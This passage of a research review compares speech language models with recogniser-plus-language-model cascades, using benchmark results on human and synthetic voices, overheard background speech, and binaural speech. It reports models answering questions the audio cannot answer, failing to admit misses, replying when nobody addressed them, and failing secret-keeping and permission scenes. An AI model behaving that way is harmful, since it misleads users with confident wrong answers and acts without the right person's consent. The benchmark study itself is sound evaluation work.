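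Differences in training could also contribute to the conflict. Choi and colleagues trained both designs on the set of possible commands, which may have helped the speech language model match an unclear sound to one of them. Billa used the models as released. Running Qwen2.5-Omni and its matched cascade on Billa's recordings would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice of model.

### Synthetic and human voices

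Synthetic speech may also favour cascades. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) compares a cascade of Whisper medium and Qwen2.5-7B with a speech language model, Qwen2-Audio. The researchers tested both on the same passages in a synthetic voice and in recordings of people reading aloud, with no added noise. They asked the same 214 written questions for each version, including 126 that the passage doesn't answer.

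| Measure | Voice | Cascade | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions answered anyway | Synthetic | 11.1% | 78.6% |
| Unanswerable questions answered anyway | Human | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | Synthetic | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | Human | 71.6% | 81.8% |

For the unanswerable questions, both systems had instructions to say so if the audio didn't contain the answer. The accuracy figures come from a run without that instruction. With human speech, the cascade went from leading on accuracy to trailing the other system by 10.2 points. Its large lead on unanswerable questions shrank to 6.3 points.

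Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the change to recognition errors. In the human recordings, Whisper turned "Monterey" into "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" into "Can Balik". Such errors explain the lower accuracy well, but it is less clear why a worse transcript would make a language model answer questions it had previously declined. Giving the cascade the correct text of the human recordings would test the explanation. If recognition errors are the cause, the cascade should then decline as often as it did with the synthetic voice. The synthetic speech also came from a single speech generator, and the two systems contain different versions of Qwen.

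This casts some doubt on the cascade's small losses in Billa's noise test, which used only synthetic voices. It makes the Korean result slightly more convincing, because direct audio did better there even with a synthetic voice. A two-by-two test that uses clear synthetic commands could also end up with too few recordings in which the recogniser misses the decisive word.

### Acting on overheard speech

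*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could use what a second person said in the background, which none of these comparisons did. It used short scenes with two or three people and an assistant. In one, Marcus is grilling in his garden when Dana says in the distance that outdoor music now has to stop by nine. Marcus later asks the assistant to switch off the patio speaker "at whatever time they just said over the fence".

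The researchers mixed 96 such English scenes at seven levels, with the background speech ranging from 8 dB louder than the foreground to 8 dB quieter. Three paid participants did the same task.

| | Background at +8 dB | Background at −8 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro used the background fact | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| People used the background fact | 98.5% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted a miss, as a share of its misses | 44.4% | 6.2% |
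| GPT Audio 1.5 admitted a miss, as a share of its misses | 23.3% | 10.5% |

Gemini did best of the models in this test. It did much worse than people when the background speech was loud, but at −8 dB people missed the fact as often as Gemini did.

As the task got harder, Gemini also flagged fewer of its misses. It missed the fact without flagging the miss in about 20 of the 96 scenes at +8 dB and about 76 at −8 dB. This resembles the overconfidence that Javadi and colleagues found when they asked models about their own transcripts. GPT Realtime 2.1 did better, flagging 42% to 56% of its misses at every level. Across the three models in this test, the share of responses that used a louder foreground fact instead rose from 6.9% to 18.4%.

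Xiong and colleagues also checked whether models stay silent when people talk only to each other. They cut scenes off before anyone had addressed the assistant, so any reply was an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro replied in 21.5% of these scenes, GPT Realtime 2.1 at its highest reasoning setting in 28.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%. Most open models replied in at least 66%. Qwen2-Audio replied in only 5.7%, but it rarely answered at all. A two-by-two test should therefore include recordings in which the right action is to do nothing.

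The results show that some models can sometimes act on background speech. They don't show that the models used words that a transcript would lack, because the researchers used a separate recogniser only to check each line before mixing, when no other voice covered it. Running a recogniser on the mixed scenes would fill in the rows of the two-by-two table.

The test also has no version with the background speech removed, so we don't know how often models guess correctly. Nine o'clock is a plausible time for music to stop, and some of the 15.6% of answers that were correct at −8 dB may be guesses. Wrong answers can be just as hard to trace. The open model Gemma 4 set the patio speaker to switch off at ten, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that it picked up Marcus's remark that the chicken wings needed ten minutes. But a background guest also asked "Nine, not ten?", so Gemma's answer may have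 come from part of the right conversation.

The researchers replaced the audio in two other kinds of scene with a correct transcript that named each speaker. One kind tested whether the assistant kept a secret, and the other whether it refused to act without the right person's permission. The two Gemini models improved by at most 10.4 percentage points and still failed 10% to 22% of the scenes. Gemma 4 improved by more than 40 points. Gemma's main difficulty in these scenes was therefore identifying who said what, while the Gemini models often extracted enough from the audio and still made the wrong decision.

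### Choosing an answer and writing it out

A model may also be able to use speech it can't transcribe. In *From Spatial Perception to Speech Recovery*, He and Liang (2026) tested MiDashengLM-Spatial, a model that takes binaural audio, which has one channel for each ear. They made 1,152 recordings in which two people start speaking at the same time from different directions.

When the researchers asked what the person in a given direction had said and offered four sentences, the model chose correctly 69.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it had to write the sentence itself, only 26.91% of its attempts had a WER of 20% or less. It did not reach that WER for both speakers in any of the 1,152 recordings, even when asked about each speaker separately.

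The score of 69% doesn't mean that the model recognised both voices, because a model that recognised only one could score almost as high. If it recognised only the person on the left, it would get every question about that person right. The four options always included both speakers' sentences, so for questions about the other speaker it could rule out the sentence it had recognised and guess among the remaining three. Its average would be (100% + 33%) ÷ 2, or about 67%.

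The model's design makes this explanation plausible. It uses both ears to locate sounds, but the encoder that captures the words receives audio only from the left ear. On 200 recordings, the model transcribed 162 of the sentences from the left and 4 from the right. When He and Liang switched the encoder to the right ear, the model transcribed 4 from the left and 172 from the right. They then gave the encoder audio from both ears and trained a small set of added parameters, about 0.027% of the model's size. The adapted model transcribed both speakers and matched them to the correct sides in 57.81% of the recordings.

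An assistant that chooses from a short list of actions has a similar advantage over a recogniser, even if it extracts no more information from the sound. A tester can check this by giving the recogniser the same list and having it score how well each command fits the audio. If the recogniser then identifies the command as often as the assistant does, the short list is enough to explain the assistant's success.
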